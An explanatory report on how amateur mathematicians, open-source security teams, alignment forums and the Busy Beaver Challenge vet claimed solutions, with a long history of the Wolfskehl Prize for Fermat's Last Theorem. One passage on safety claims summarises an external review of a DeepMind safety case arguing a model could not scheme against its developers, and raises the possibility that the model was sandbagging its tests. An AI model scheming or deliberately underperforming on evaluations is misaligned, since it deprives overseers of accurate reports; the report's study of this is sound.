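# How nonacademic research communities vet claimed solutions to hard open problems

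## What makes a claimed solution hard to check

A claimed solution is a public statement that someone has solved a recognised open problem, or has shown that a system is safe or broken. Famous problems regularly attract such claims. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that claimed proofs of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers, appear every year and almost all are wrong. The claimant is the person or group making the claim, and a reviewer is anyone who checks it, with or without pay or credentials.

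At an academic journal, an editor looks at each paper and finds referees for those that seem worth a closer reading. Selective journals send only a minority of papers to referees. Editors at *Science* reject about 80 percent of submissions before peer review, according to the University of Vermont. In this report, a research community is nonacademic when its review happens outside journals and university departments. Academics may take part and often do the hardest checking, but no editor assigns them the job and nobody is obliged to reach a verdict.

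Amateur mathematics is the oldest of these communities. Hobbyists were mailing proofs to professors even before 1908, when the announcement of a German prize for Fermat's Last Theorem multiplied their number. Much of this exchange now happens on blogs, chat servers and shared code repositories, where amateurs and professional mathematicians write in the same threads.

Open-source security teams look after software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and strangers send them reports of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. A widely used project may have only a handful of people to read those reports, as has been the case with curl, a data transfer tool.

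The AI alignment forums are the youngest of these communities. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend. Discussion of it began on mailing lists and blogs and later settled on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Readers there comment and vote on posts, some of which propose ways to align systems far more capable than any in existence. Outsiders have also submitted proposals through prize contests, including one in 2022 on how to get an AI model to report the information it holds.

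How hard a claim is to check depends on what could settle it. Reviewers can check a mathematical proof step by step, and they can reproduce a software flaw. A claim that a system is safe, or that an alignment method will work on future AI, is harder to check because hardly anything would confirm it, although reviewers could refute it with a counterexample, a specific case in which the solution fails.

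### Proofs and proof assistants

In principle, a reviewer can check a proof without trusting its author, because each step either follows from what came before or does not. But a proof can be very long. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil posted on November 20, 2026 a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis. The draft was 940 pages long, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models. These reports did not settle whether the proof was correct. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage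 doubted the proof but would not take the AI reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that an author could easily fix.

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof line by line, so people don't have to. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step against a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are two such programs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives a toy example in Lean. Suppose *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, and the user wants to show that *a* ≤ *c* + 1. The user cites one known fact to get *a* ≤ *c* and another to get from there to *a* ≤ *c* + 1. Lean turns those commands into a single formal derivation. A small trusted part of the program, called the kernel, checks only that derivation, so the result doesn't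 depend on whether a professor, an amateur or an AI model typed the commands.

For a long time, this certainty required laborious translation. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years, as Hales recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). AI has greatly reduced that work. Hales also describes how Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The day Vakil posted Masullo's draft, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, although no human had read it from end to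 end. It was settled sooner than a proof that an expert had studied for months.

People still have to check the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the kernel checks only proofs, so a formally valid proof may establish something other than what the claimant says it does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how small the error can be in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that only requires natural numbers is false, because 0*ⁿ* + 0*ⁿ* = 0*ⁿ*. Lean accepts that version as a well-formed statement, though no sound proof of it could exist. Buzzard also counted about 38 papers, out of 290 that OpenAI had released with Lean code, whose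 code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would have been misled.

Buzzard therefore asks four questions of any such proof. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper? Will the code compile on someone else's machine? Is the theorem it proves the stated one? Could Lean be accepting the proof only because of a bug in the kernel? The Riemann proof did well on the first question because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. By contrast, when Buzzard wrote, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who said they had checked them carefully.

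### Flaws that a reviewer can trigger

Someone who reports a software flaw can attach a reproducer, a script or input that triggers the flaw, so the reviewer can check the report by running it. Without one, the reviewer has to read the code and work out whether the described failure could occur, which may take hours and turn up no flaw.

Proof checkers can have bugs of their own, as Lean did in July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "False", a statement from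 which anything follows, and this exposed a missing check in the kernel. De Moura writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after that report. Within days, a report on a public security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) included its own packaged demonstration of the bug.

Gopinathan's short reproducer let anyone test whether Lean would accept an obviously false statement, so nobody had to find the mistake in an argument about the Collatz conjecture. The episode also shows how hard it is to fool two independent checkers. The false proof passed both because of two unrelated bugs, and the bug in nanoda had already been fixed in its current version. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean has since added more checkers, one with a proof of its own consistency relative to standard set theory.

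### Claims of safety

A demonstration can show that a flaw exists, but not that there are no others. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley argues that observation can establish that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. For example, a year without a break-in is compatible with a flaw that nobody has found yet.

Formal proof helps up to a point, but a proof about a system covers a mathematical model of it, and the model leaves things out. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Researchers proved that information in it could flow through storage only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, Spectre, a flaw in the underlying processor, violated that property.

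The gap between evidence and claim is even wider for AI systems. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, claiming that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or work covertly against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents three counter-cases. In one, the reviewers objected that the tests recorded behaviour in particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. DeepMind had also not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. More tests of the same kind would have strengthened the argument but would not have proved that the model lacked those capabilities.

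An alignment method meant for future AI is even harder to check, because the system it is supposed to work on does not exist yet, so neither the claimant nor a reviewer can test the method on it. A reviewer can describe a situation in which the method would fail, but the claimant can reply that the situation is unrealistic, or patch the method and ask for another review.

### Screening a thousand claims

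Reviewers can accept an unsound claim (a false acceptance) or refuse or ignore a sound one (a false rejection). How much each error matters depends heavily on the base rate, the share of incoming claims that are sound. When the base rate is low, a community that checked every claim in full would spend nearly all its time on claims that fail. Communities therefore use triage, a quick first look to decide which claims get a full check.

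Suppose 1,000 claims arrive, 5 of them are sound, and a full check takes 10 hours and never errs. Checking every claim in full would take 10,000 hours. Screening them all first, with a 6-minute screen that passes 90 percent of sound claims and 5 percent of unsound ones, would take 100 hours. On average, 4.5 sound claims and 49.75 unsound ones would pass, and checking those in full would take another 542.5 hours. The screen would therefore cut the total to about 643 hours, a reduction of more than 90 percent, but would reject half a sound claim on average. About one in 12 of the claims that pass would be sound, compared with one in 200 of those that arrived.

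That calculation assumes reviewers treat all sound claims alike, which they generally don't. A reviewer with six minutes relies on cues such as where the paper appeared, whether the notation looks familiar, and whether the author seems to know the earlier work. In *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, Aaronson criticized a claimed quantum method for factoring numbers. His decisive objection was that the method needed exponentially many values computed in advance, but he also counted the paper's appearance on a lesser-known preprint server as a warning sign. Unlike the mathematical objection, that warning sign would count equally against a correct paper by someone who didn't know where the field posts its work.

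If two of the five sound claims look unconventional, and the screen passes only 40 percent of such claims, then on average 2.7 of the three ordinary claims and 0.8 of the two unconventional ones reach the full check. That is 3.5 of the five, so the expected loss triples from 0.5 to 1.5 sound claims.

| How the community reviews | Hours of work | Sound claims found | Sound claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
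| Full check of everything | 10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Screen passes 90% of sound claims, 5% of unsound | 643 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Same screen, but only 40% of the two unconventional sound claims pass | 633 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Looser screen passes 90% of all sound claims, 10% of unsound | 1,140 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The biased screen takes ten fewer hours than the fair one because it sends one fewer sound claim to a full check. A community that tracked only its workload would record a slight improvement. The last row shows one possible case in which the lost claims are recovered. If the only way to treat odd-looking claims fairly is to let twice as many unsound ones through, recovering each sound claim takes about 508 hours.

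The number of claims also matters. If 10,000 claims arrive and only the same five are sound, the original screen leaves reviewers with about 6,040 hours of work, and they still find only 4.5 sound claims on average. Making claims easier to produce therefore adds to reviewers' work, even if none of the extra claims are sound and the screen works as well as before.

Reviewers triage well when they look for something in the claim itself that settles whether it is correct. In May 2025 a newcomer to the Lean community's chat server announced a complete formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis in the thread *MENTA v6* (González, 2025). Five minutes later Michael Rothgang pointed to a line that the code's own comments labelled a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. An older thread, *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH* (Fabricius, 2021), also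 got a quick answer, but for a different reason. Fabricius suggested that Lean users verify a proof which, he wrote, an expert committee in India had found correct after a year-long open review. Patrick Massot answered within 15 minutes that people had known about the error for years. Buzzard added that verifying the proof was not the Lean community's job.

### Why false rejections go uncounted

Wrongly accepted solutions are easier to discover than wrongly rejected ones because people keep examining an accepted result. They cite it, build on it or attack it, and a single counterexample is enough to expose a mistake. The false Collatz disproof, for example, lasted three days. After a rejection, the claimant may give up, and nobody else has much reason to look again. Most known false rejections are ones that later became famous, so they are a poor guide to how many there were.

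A community could check a random sample of the claims it rejected, but it would probably find no sound ones. With the biased screen above, about 947 rejected claims contain 1.5 sound ones on average. Fully checking 100 of the rejected claims would take 1,000 hours, more than the entire review process, and would find an average of 0.16 sound claims. Finding none would therefore be only weak evidence that the screen had rejected no sound claims.

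Sound solutions that reviewers have wrongly rejected are hard to find because they are mixed in with a large number of rejected claims that nobody examines. Software testers have a similar difficulty with errors among the cases a tool has passed. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, by Regehr and Livinskii, describes testing Alive2, a program that checks whether a compiler has changed the meaning of code while optimising it. False alarms were fairly easy to find because there were few alarms and the testers could look closely at each one. Missed alarms were harder to find because they were among the many cases that had passed. To find them, the testers took randomly generated functions, altered each slightly, ran both versions, kept the pairs that behaved differently and used Alive2 to compare them. A similar test for reviewers would be to secretly add claims already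 known to be sound, rewritten to look unfamiliar, to the queue and count how many pass review.

Adding a second reader takes less time. Zung, Benner and Chescheir examine this practice in *Editorial Rejections in Obstetrics & Gynecology*, which describes a medical journal where a designated editorial board member reviewed the manuscripts that editors proposed to reject. In the worked example, another six-minute look at every rejected claim would take about 95 hours, plus the time for a full check of any claim the second reader rescued. A second reader helps only if the two readers have different blind spots. If both distrust the same preprint server, they will agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that the first rejection was right.

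Some rejections are also impossible to overturn by argument. Herley shows that the asymmetry in security also means no observation can refute the claim that a precaution is *necessary*. If a reviewer rejects a design because it lacks a certain safeguard, the designer can point to years without a breach, and the reviewer can answer that the breach has not happened yet. Such requirements are easy to add and very hard to remove, and the community records every sound proposal that fails to meet one as a correct rejection.

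## The Wolfskehl Prize and the Fermat clinic

Before the 1908 prize drew them to Fermat's Last Theorem, the favourite problem of amateur mathematicians was squaring the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. For a circle of radius 1, the square's sides must have length √π. In 1882 the German mathematician Ferdinand Lindemann showed that this is impossible by proving that π is transcendental, meaning it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Every length that a ruler and compass can produce does solve such an equation. Before Lindemann's proof, reviewers had good reason to expect every attempt to fail, but they couldn't prove that it would.

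### Circle-squarers in Paris and Berlin

The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris remarked in 1701 that geometers would long since have declared squaring the circle impossible if they were willing to settle for strong likelihood, but it kept reading attempts. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than 300 memoirs on the subject between 1686 and 1775. The one that prompted the Academy to stop came from la Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, whose first attempt it had criticised severely three years before. He put π at 256/81, or about 3.16, by defining the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. On May 3, 1775, the Academy voted to stop receiving and examining memoirs on squaring the circle, angle trisection and perpetual motion.

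Academy members could often refute a memoir without following its argument. In 1751 François Nicole and Patrick d'Arcy examined one that gave the circumference of a circle as 69/22 times its diameter, or about 3.136. They ignored its metaphysics and checked the number. The perimeter of a polygon drawn inside a circle is always less than the circumference, and Nicole's tables put the perimeter of a 96-sided one at 3.139 times the diameter, so the memoir's value was too small. Academy members could refute any other wrong value for π in the same way.

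Refuting a memoir did not stop its author from sending another. Between 1742 and 1745 the mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports on ten successive memoirs by a cleric named Ancelot, all containing the same error in slightly different forms. After that he seldom wrote more than a few lines on the subject, and on one memoir he noted only that it was worthless. Other members thought reviewers could teach circle-squarers where they went wrong. One of them, the astronomer Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, took on nearly all the reports for more than ten years. In 1775 he also took charge of an astronomical yearbook and had much less time. Jacob thinks Jeaurat's willingness to do the work is probably why the ban came so late.

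The Academy gave four reasons for refusing to read the memoirs. Newton and James Gregory had proved a related construction impossible, 70 years of experience had shown that criticism persuaded nobody, a false rumour of a large reward kept the memoirs coming, and the obsession had ruined families. The impossibility argument was weaker than it looked, because the proof concerned arbitrary sectors of a circle and the Academy only supposed that it extended to the whole circle. The claim about ruined families was exaggerated, since around ten of the about 150 authors Jacob identified defended their work unreasonably. Lindemann's theorem later showed that the Academy had missed no sound solution, but its members could not have known that in 1775.

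Prussian officials began with the opposite policy. August Crelle, who founded a leading mathematical journal in 1826, became an adviser to the Prussian education ministry in 1828, and the ministry passed him the circle-squaring papers it received. Schubring's *Conflitos entre matemáticos profissionais e amadores* (2017) describes how Crelle studied each paper and explained its errors to the author. In 1841 Crelle wrote that he could not reject any proof in advance, because nobody had yet shown the construction to be impossible. Some authors ignored his explanations and sent new versions with new mistakes. He also recommended that schools teach what the Greek problem required, since many authors had solved a different one, for instance by measuring a circle mechanically.

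This was practical because there were few papers. Schubring found 40 authors in the ministry's files for 1820 to 1890, and none submitted more than five times. Even so, the policy hardly outlasted Crelle. His successor as reviewer, the number theorist Ernst Kummer, read the papers but sent only brief answers. From late 1858, officials usually filed submissions or returned them without consulting a mathematician.

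After Lindemann's proof, officials began to ask whether the authors were sane. In 1883 the mathematician Leopold Kronecker called one of them, an Italian count, mathematically *unzurechnungsfähig*, which means "not responsible for his actions" and can also mean "insane". Four years later the ministry asked the Berlin police about a retired mason who had sent in a solution. The police knew of nothing against him and no sign of insanity. In 1896 they reported that another author seemed mentally ill. None of this helped anyone judge the mathematics, and by then a one-sentence reply citing Lindemann would have been enough to reject any attempt.

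### The rules of 1908

Fermat's Last Theorem had no such impossibility proof, so any claimed solution might have been correct. Earlier prizes for it had drawn few entries. Corry (2007), in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem*, reports that the Paris Academy received five memoirs in 1850 and eleven in 1853, found none worthy, and in 1856 gave the prize to Kummer, who had not entered. A Belgian competition in 1883 drew two entries.

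Paul Wolfskehl greatly increased the reward for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A banker's son from Darmstadt, he trained as a doctor, developed multiple sclerosis, turned to mathematics and studied under Kummer. When he died in 1906, he left 100,000 marks (about 1.6 million euros today, by Schubring's estimate) for a proof. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen, later the Göttingen Academy, was to judge the entries.

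The Academy tried to protect itself from the start. Its announcement of June 27, 1908, which a French mathematical journal printed as *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), set these conditions:

- The Academy would accept no manuscripts. It would consider only work that had appeared in a periodical or was on sale as a book.
- Authors should send at least five printed copies.
- The work had to be in a language that the judges understood, or come with a reliable translation.
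- The Academy would award the prize no sooner than two years after publication, so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad could give their opinion on whether the proof was correct.

The fuller English text in Ribenboim's *13 Lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem* (1979) adds that the offer would lapse if the Academy had not awarded the prize by September 13, 2007.

These conditions moved most of the reviewing outside the Academy. Journal editors and publishers would screen the proofs, and mathematicians around the world would check the remaining ones fully, without pay from the fund. The Academy would have to act only on a proof that had passed both stages. The plan depended on editors and publishers refusing bad work, and on enough competent readers taking an interest in the rest.

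Historians disagree about whether a disproof would also have won the prize. Rowe (2018), in *Poincaré Week in Göttingen, 22–28 April 1909*, writes that Wolfskehl's will rewarded either a proof or a counterexample. Simon Singh writes in *Fermat's Last Theorem* that a disproof would have earned nothing, and the published announcement offers the money only for a proof. If the announcement governed, the Academy had excluded the kind of entry that would have been easiest to judge, since a counterexample would have consisted of three whole numbers and an exponent, which a clerk could have checked by multiplication.

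### How amateurs got into print

The print rule failed because the Academy had not said who must publish the proofs. Some amateurs paid printers to produce their proofs as booklets, some no longer than seven pages. Others found periodicals whose editors could not judge a proof. Schubring lists two insurance papers, a bulletin for engineers of the Austrian state railways and a supplement to a Munich newspaper. A claimant needed some money or a friendly editor to satisfy the rule, so satisfying it showed little about whether the proof was correct.

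Accounts of the prize often say that 621 proofs reached Göttingen in the first year. Times Higher Education, for example, reported in 1997 that over 620 people had claimed a proof within a year. The number comes from the Academy's files, where it covers both solutions and inquiries, such as letters asking about the prize. Most of the 621 items were not proofs. The solutions from that year fill two folders, and the first holds 48, so Schubring estimates that there were about 100, assuming the second folder holds about as many as the first.

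| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1907–1908 | 621 | Solutions and inquiries together |
| 1907–1908 | about 100 | Solutions alone (Schubring's estimate) |
| 1908–1909 | 70 | Solutions |
| 1910 | 63 | Submissions |
| 1939 | 35 | Submissions |
| 1908–1943 | about 1,400 | Solutions that met the formal conditions (estimate) |
| All years | about 5,000 | Submissions of every kind (estimate) |

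The Academy never kept a full inventory, so the totals are rough. Corry, citing a 1912 booklet, reports that authors published more than 1,000 false proofs between 1908 and 1912. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 230 solutions the Academy received in its first three counting periods, unless many authors published proofs without sending them to Göttingen.

If Schubring's totals are about right, some 3,600 submissions did not meet the formal conditions. These conditions gave the Academy grounds to refuse most submissions, but they did not stop people from writing, and the Academy still received about 40 formally acceptable proofs a year.

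### Fleck's clinic

The Göttingen mathematicians were not eager to read these proofs themselves. The Academy sent the 70 papers from the second year to a Dr. Fränkel and the 63 from 1910 to Albert Fleck, both in Berlin.

Fleck was a practising physician who held no university post. He had studied mathematics for eight semesters before switching to medicine for another eight, and he attended meetings of the Berlin Mathematical Society. He checked the proofs at his desk, an operation that mathematicians in the city called the Fermat clinic. In 1914 the Berlin Academy of Sciences gave him its silver Leibniz medal for finding the errors in many attempts. The Nazis later classified him as a Jew and restricted his medical practice, and he died in Berlin in 1943.

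His reviews appeared in *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik*, a journal that many schoolteachers read. Authors had been sending it proofs in the hope that publication there would qualify them for the prize. The editors had Fleck review these proofs rather than printing them or returning them without comment, and published the reviews alongside those of papers that Göttingen had passed on. The journal ran 42 reviews in 1909, 34 in 1910 and 35 in 1911. Of these 111, the mathematician Oskar Perron wrote 11, the schoolteacher Philipp Maennchen wrote three, and Fleck wrote the other 97. He examined many more proofs than that, but nobody knows how many.

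A published review named the author, gave his profession where known and explained what was wrong. One of the first concerned Johann Kleiber, a Munich schoolteacher who had published a three-page proof in a popular science magazine and thought the theorem simple enough for senior pupils to attempt. Fleck ignored the boasting and pointed out unjustified substitutions. Benno Lind's 45-page monograph needed a review of two and a half pages. Fleck found that its first 26 equations were correct but already known, and that the errors began at equation 27.

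None of the 111 proofs was sound. Lipke (1912), in *Shorter Notices*, surveyed the whole series for American readers and wrote that none of the proofs contained anything of value for solving the problem. The proofs' authors included engineers, artillery captains, judges, pharmacists and cabinet ministers. Some sent in a second or third attempt after Fleck or one of his colleagues had shown the first to be wrong, as the Paris circle-squarers had done. Lipke hoped that the editors would continue the work for the 96 years the prize had left to run, but the journal published no more reviews from 1912 on and gave no reason.

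### Ten ways to go wrong

Setting aside plain slips in algebra, Lipke sorted almost all the errors into ten types:

1. assuming the converse of a theorem after proving only the theorem itself;
2. skipping steps whose proof is impossible or as hard as Fermat's theorem;
3. assuming that expressions which satisfy an equation are the only ones that do;
4. reasoning in a circle;
5. drawing general conclusions from theorems proved only for a particular value;
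6. confusing the factors of an algebraic expression with the factors of a number;
7. not knowing simple facts about factors and divisibility;
8. making mistakes in the elementary theory of congruences, which deals with remainders after division;
9. assuming that the unknown numbers have a particular form;
10. assuming without proof that a complicated fraction must be a whole number.

He classed the first five as errors of logic and the rest as closer to number theory, and found all ten about equally common. A reviewer who knew the list would have known where to look for errors in the next proof, but could not have used it to show that a proof was correct, since a proof can avoid all ten errors and still be wrong.

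Lind's monograph contains a clear case of the eighth type. He relied on the rule that if *x* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by 3, then *xⁿ* and *aⁿ* leave the same remainder when divided by 9, for every odd prime *n*. Take *x* = 4 and *a* = 1, which both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The rule works for *n* = 3, since 4³ = 64 = 7 × 9 + 1 and 1³ = 1, but it fails for *n* = 5, since 4⁵ = 1,024 = 113 × 9 + 7 and 1⁵ = 1.

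The algebra shows why. If *x* = *a* + 3*k*, then *xⁿ* equals *aⁿ* + 3*nkaⁿ*⁻¹ plus terms that are all multiples of 9. When *n* is 3, the middle term is also a multiple of 9, but for other primes it usually isn't. The rule's failure invalidated everything Lind had based on it. He nevertheless objected to parts of Fleck's review, and Fleck answered him at greater length in 1911.

Errors of the sixth type can be harder to see. Math Chat's *Readers Fault One-Page Proof of Fermat* (1999) asked readers to find the flaw in a short proof by Rob Connelly. The proof supposes that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*, writes *z* as *y* + *b*, and shows that *y* + *b* divides an expression *F*(*y*). It then concludes that *F*(−*b*) must be 0, which leads to a contradiction. That step is valid if *y* + *b* is an algebraic factor of *F*(*y*), but the proof shows only that the number *y* + *b* divides the number *F*(*y*).

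The case 3² + 4² = 5² shows the difference. With *y* = 3 and *b* = 2, the expression is −3*y* − 1 = −10, which is divisible by *y* + 2 = 5. But *y* + 2 is not a factor of the polynomial −3*y* − 1, because putting *y* = −2 gives 5, not 0. Elliot Kearsley, one of the readers, had noticed a quicker objection. The argument never uses the condition that *n* is greater than 2, so if it were correct, it would also prove that 3² + 4² = 5² is impossible. Like Nicole's polygon, this objection lets a reviewer reject the proof before finding the faulty line.

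### A famous name and a partial result

Lindemann's own attempts failed the same check. After settling the circle problem, he was confident that he could settle Fermat's too. He published an attempt in 1901, then withdrew it in a 66-page paper of 1907 that offered a new proof. The Munich Academy had to print that paper because he had read it to his section. Fleck found many errors in its number theory. Lindemann's next attempt was an 82-page book from a Leipzig publisher, and Fleck found mistakes in its congruences as well. Fleck published both reviews in 1909.

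Screening by reputation would have let Lindemann's work through, and the print rule did not stop it. Fleck caught the errors by reading the mathematics, much as he read Kleiber's. He was a part-time reviewer who refuted one of the best-known mathematicians in Germany, which is good evidence for the method, although Lindemann's errors do not seem to have been subtle.

The fund did pay for one piece of sound work. In 1909 Arthur Wieferich proved that if the equation has a solution for a prime exponent *p* in which *p* divides none of the three numbers, then 2*ᵖ*⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*². For *p* = 5, 2⁴ is 16, which leaves remainder 16 when divided by 25, so no such solution exists. Lipke gives the award as 1,000 marks, or one percent of the prize. Corry gives 100 marks, but Lipke was writing only three years after the payment.

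Wieferich had narrowed the problem without claiming to prove the theorem. Other mathematicians could check and extend his result, and several soon did. Corry found a cluster of papers on the theorem from 1909 onward by established researchers, some of whom had never published on it before, although Singh writes that the prize aroused little interest among serious mathematicians. One of these researchers, Philipp Furtwängler, said in a footnote that the attention created by the prize had led him to publish at once, although he was not yet satisfied with his results. The Academy also spent interest from the fund on visiting lecturers, among them Henri Poincaré in 1909 and Niels Bohr in 1922. The prize therefore had real benefits to set against the many hours that reviewers lost to false proofs, though none of those benefits came from the amateurs.

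### Landau's form letter

The best-known story about the prize concerns Edmund Landau, who became a professor in Göttingen in 1909 and took charge of the correspondence. He is said to have printed a standard reply with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and to have had his students fill them in. Corry prints the wording and calls the story well known, but cites no source for it. In Singh's version, Landau had hundreds of cards printed instead of a letter. The story may be true, but neither account confirms it.

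Later practice in Göttingen was similar. F. Schlichting, a mathematician there who was then handling the submissions, described it in a March 1974 letter that Ribenboim reproduces. An official of the Academy sorted the manuscripts into two piles. The official returned complete nonsense immediately and sent anything that looked like mathematics to the mathematics department, where an assistant had to read it, find a mistake and reply. The Academy was therefore answering manuscripts that it was supposed to refuse under its own rules. Schlichting found that nearly all the proofs used only school mathematics, but some were very hard to follow. He had shown a few to physicians, who diagnosed schizophrenia.

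Stopping at the first fatal mistake saves time because the reviewer can skip the pages that depend on it. But the author learns less than from Crelle's letters, and an author told of only one error may patch it and write again. Schlichting's department received three or four letters a month, or about 40 a year, when the prize was worth little more than 10,000 Deutschmarks. That is close to the 35 that the Academy counted in 1939. The size of the original prize probably explains the rush after 1908, but the later letters seem to have depended much less on the money.

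### Wiles and the two-year wait

The Academy had no occasion to use its waiting rule for 85 years. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof at the end of a series of lectures. He had worked on it alone and in secret for seven years. The news reached the front page of *The New York Times* the next day, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*. When Wiles submitted the proof for checking, reviewers found a gap, which he finished repairing in 1994. The corrected proof appeared in print in 1995.

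The Academy gave Andrew Wiles the prize in 1997, when it was worth about 75,000 Deutschmarks. The Daily Telegraph's *The Wolfskehl Prize* says the Academy had demanded two years of verification first. But the 1908 rules only required the Academy to wait while other mathematicians looked for objections, and they found none that mattered.

The required two-year wait after publication caught no error in the one case where the Academy applied it, and it delayed payment for a sound proof. Specialists had already found the gap in Wiles's 1993 proof by reading the manuscript closely before publication. If the Academy had paid on announcement, it would have paid for the proof with the gap, but requiring publication first was enough to prevent that.

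## The Busy Beaver Challenge

The Busy Beaver problem breaks into millions of separate questions, whereas a claimed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a single argument that Fleck could refute by finding one bad step. In 2022 an online group set out to answer all the questions for a case that had been open for decades. Most of its contributors had no academic affiliation, and some never gave their real names.

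The problem concerns Turing machines, which are imaginary computers of a very simple kind. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a few states. For each state and symbol, a rule fixes which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine halts when it reaches a combination for which it has no rule. Here is a machine with two states:

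| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

Suppose the machine starts in state A on a blank tape, where every cell holds 0. It writes 1, moves right and enters state B. It writes another 1, moves left and returns to state A. It is now on the first 1, so it moves left onto a blank cell and enters state B. It writes 1 there, moves left and returns to state A. It then writes a fourth 1, moves right and enters state B, where it reads a 1 and halts on its sixth step. Some two-state machines run forever, but none that halts takes more than six steps, so the second Busy Beaver value, BB(2), is 6.

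The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962, and by 1983 researchers had proved that BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody found a longer run, and in 2020 Aaronson conjectured that there is none.

To prove the conjecture, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts by then or never halts. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the rules, but many differ only in their labels or in rules that the machine never uses. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out such duplicates. A reviewer can confirm that a machine halts by running it, but no run is long enough to show that a machine never halts.

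No algorithm can determine for every machine whether it halts, and for some machines the question is as hard as a famous problem. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, a 1742 claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. In 2022 nobody knew whether the question was that hard for any five-state machine.

### Claims that reviewers could not check

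Even the accepted value for four states rested partly on one man's judgement. Allen Brady, who published the proof in 1983, read through long printouts of the last remaining machines' behaviour. He wrote that he had determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. He was right, but readers had to trust him or repeat the work.

Two people later claimed to have come close to settling the five-state case. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program of about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal that he said left only 43 machines open. In 2008 Joachim Hertel described a method that left 1,000 machines open, and claimed to have settled 900 of those by hand. As far as Blanchard and colleagues know, he released neither the code nor the 900 proofs. They add that checking the proofs would have been tedious even if he had.

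Skelet's program gave the accepted answer for four states, which was some evidence that it worked. It could still have been wrong about some five-state machines, and a reviewer could only check by working out what 6,000 unexplained lines of code did. Almost 20 years later, a contributor called savask did this for one of Skelet's methods. Others simplified and improved the method, and in the final proof it settled about 99.9 percent of the machines left after a check for loops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Skelet had listed some of them as unsolved and marked the others as easy to prove by hand. His results were a very good guide to where the difficulty lay, but reviewers could not have accepted them as a proof.

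### How a decider works

Tristan Stérin founded the Busy Beaver Challenge, or bbchallenge, in 2022. It consists of a website, a forum, a wiki and a Discord server. The website offered a database of 88,664,064 machines that had not halted within the conjectured limit. Contributors could prove the conjecture by showing that none of these machines ever halts. The number of machines still undecided was a public measure of progress, which Blanchard and colleagues think encouraged people to take part.

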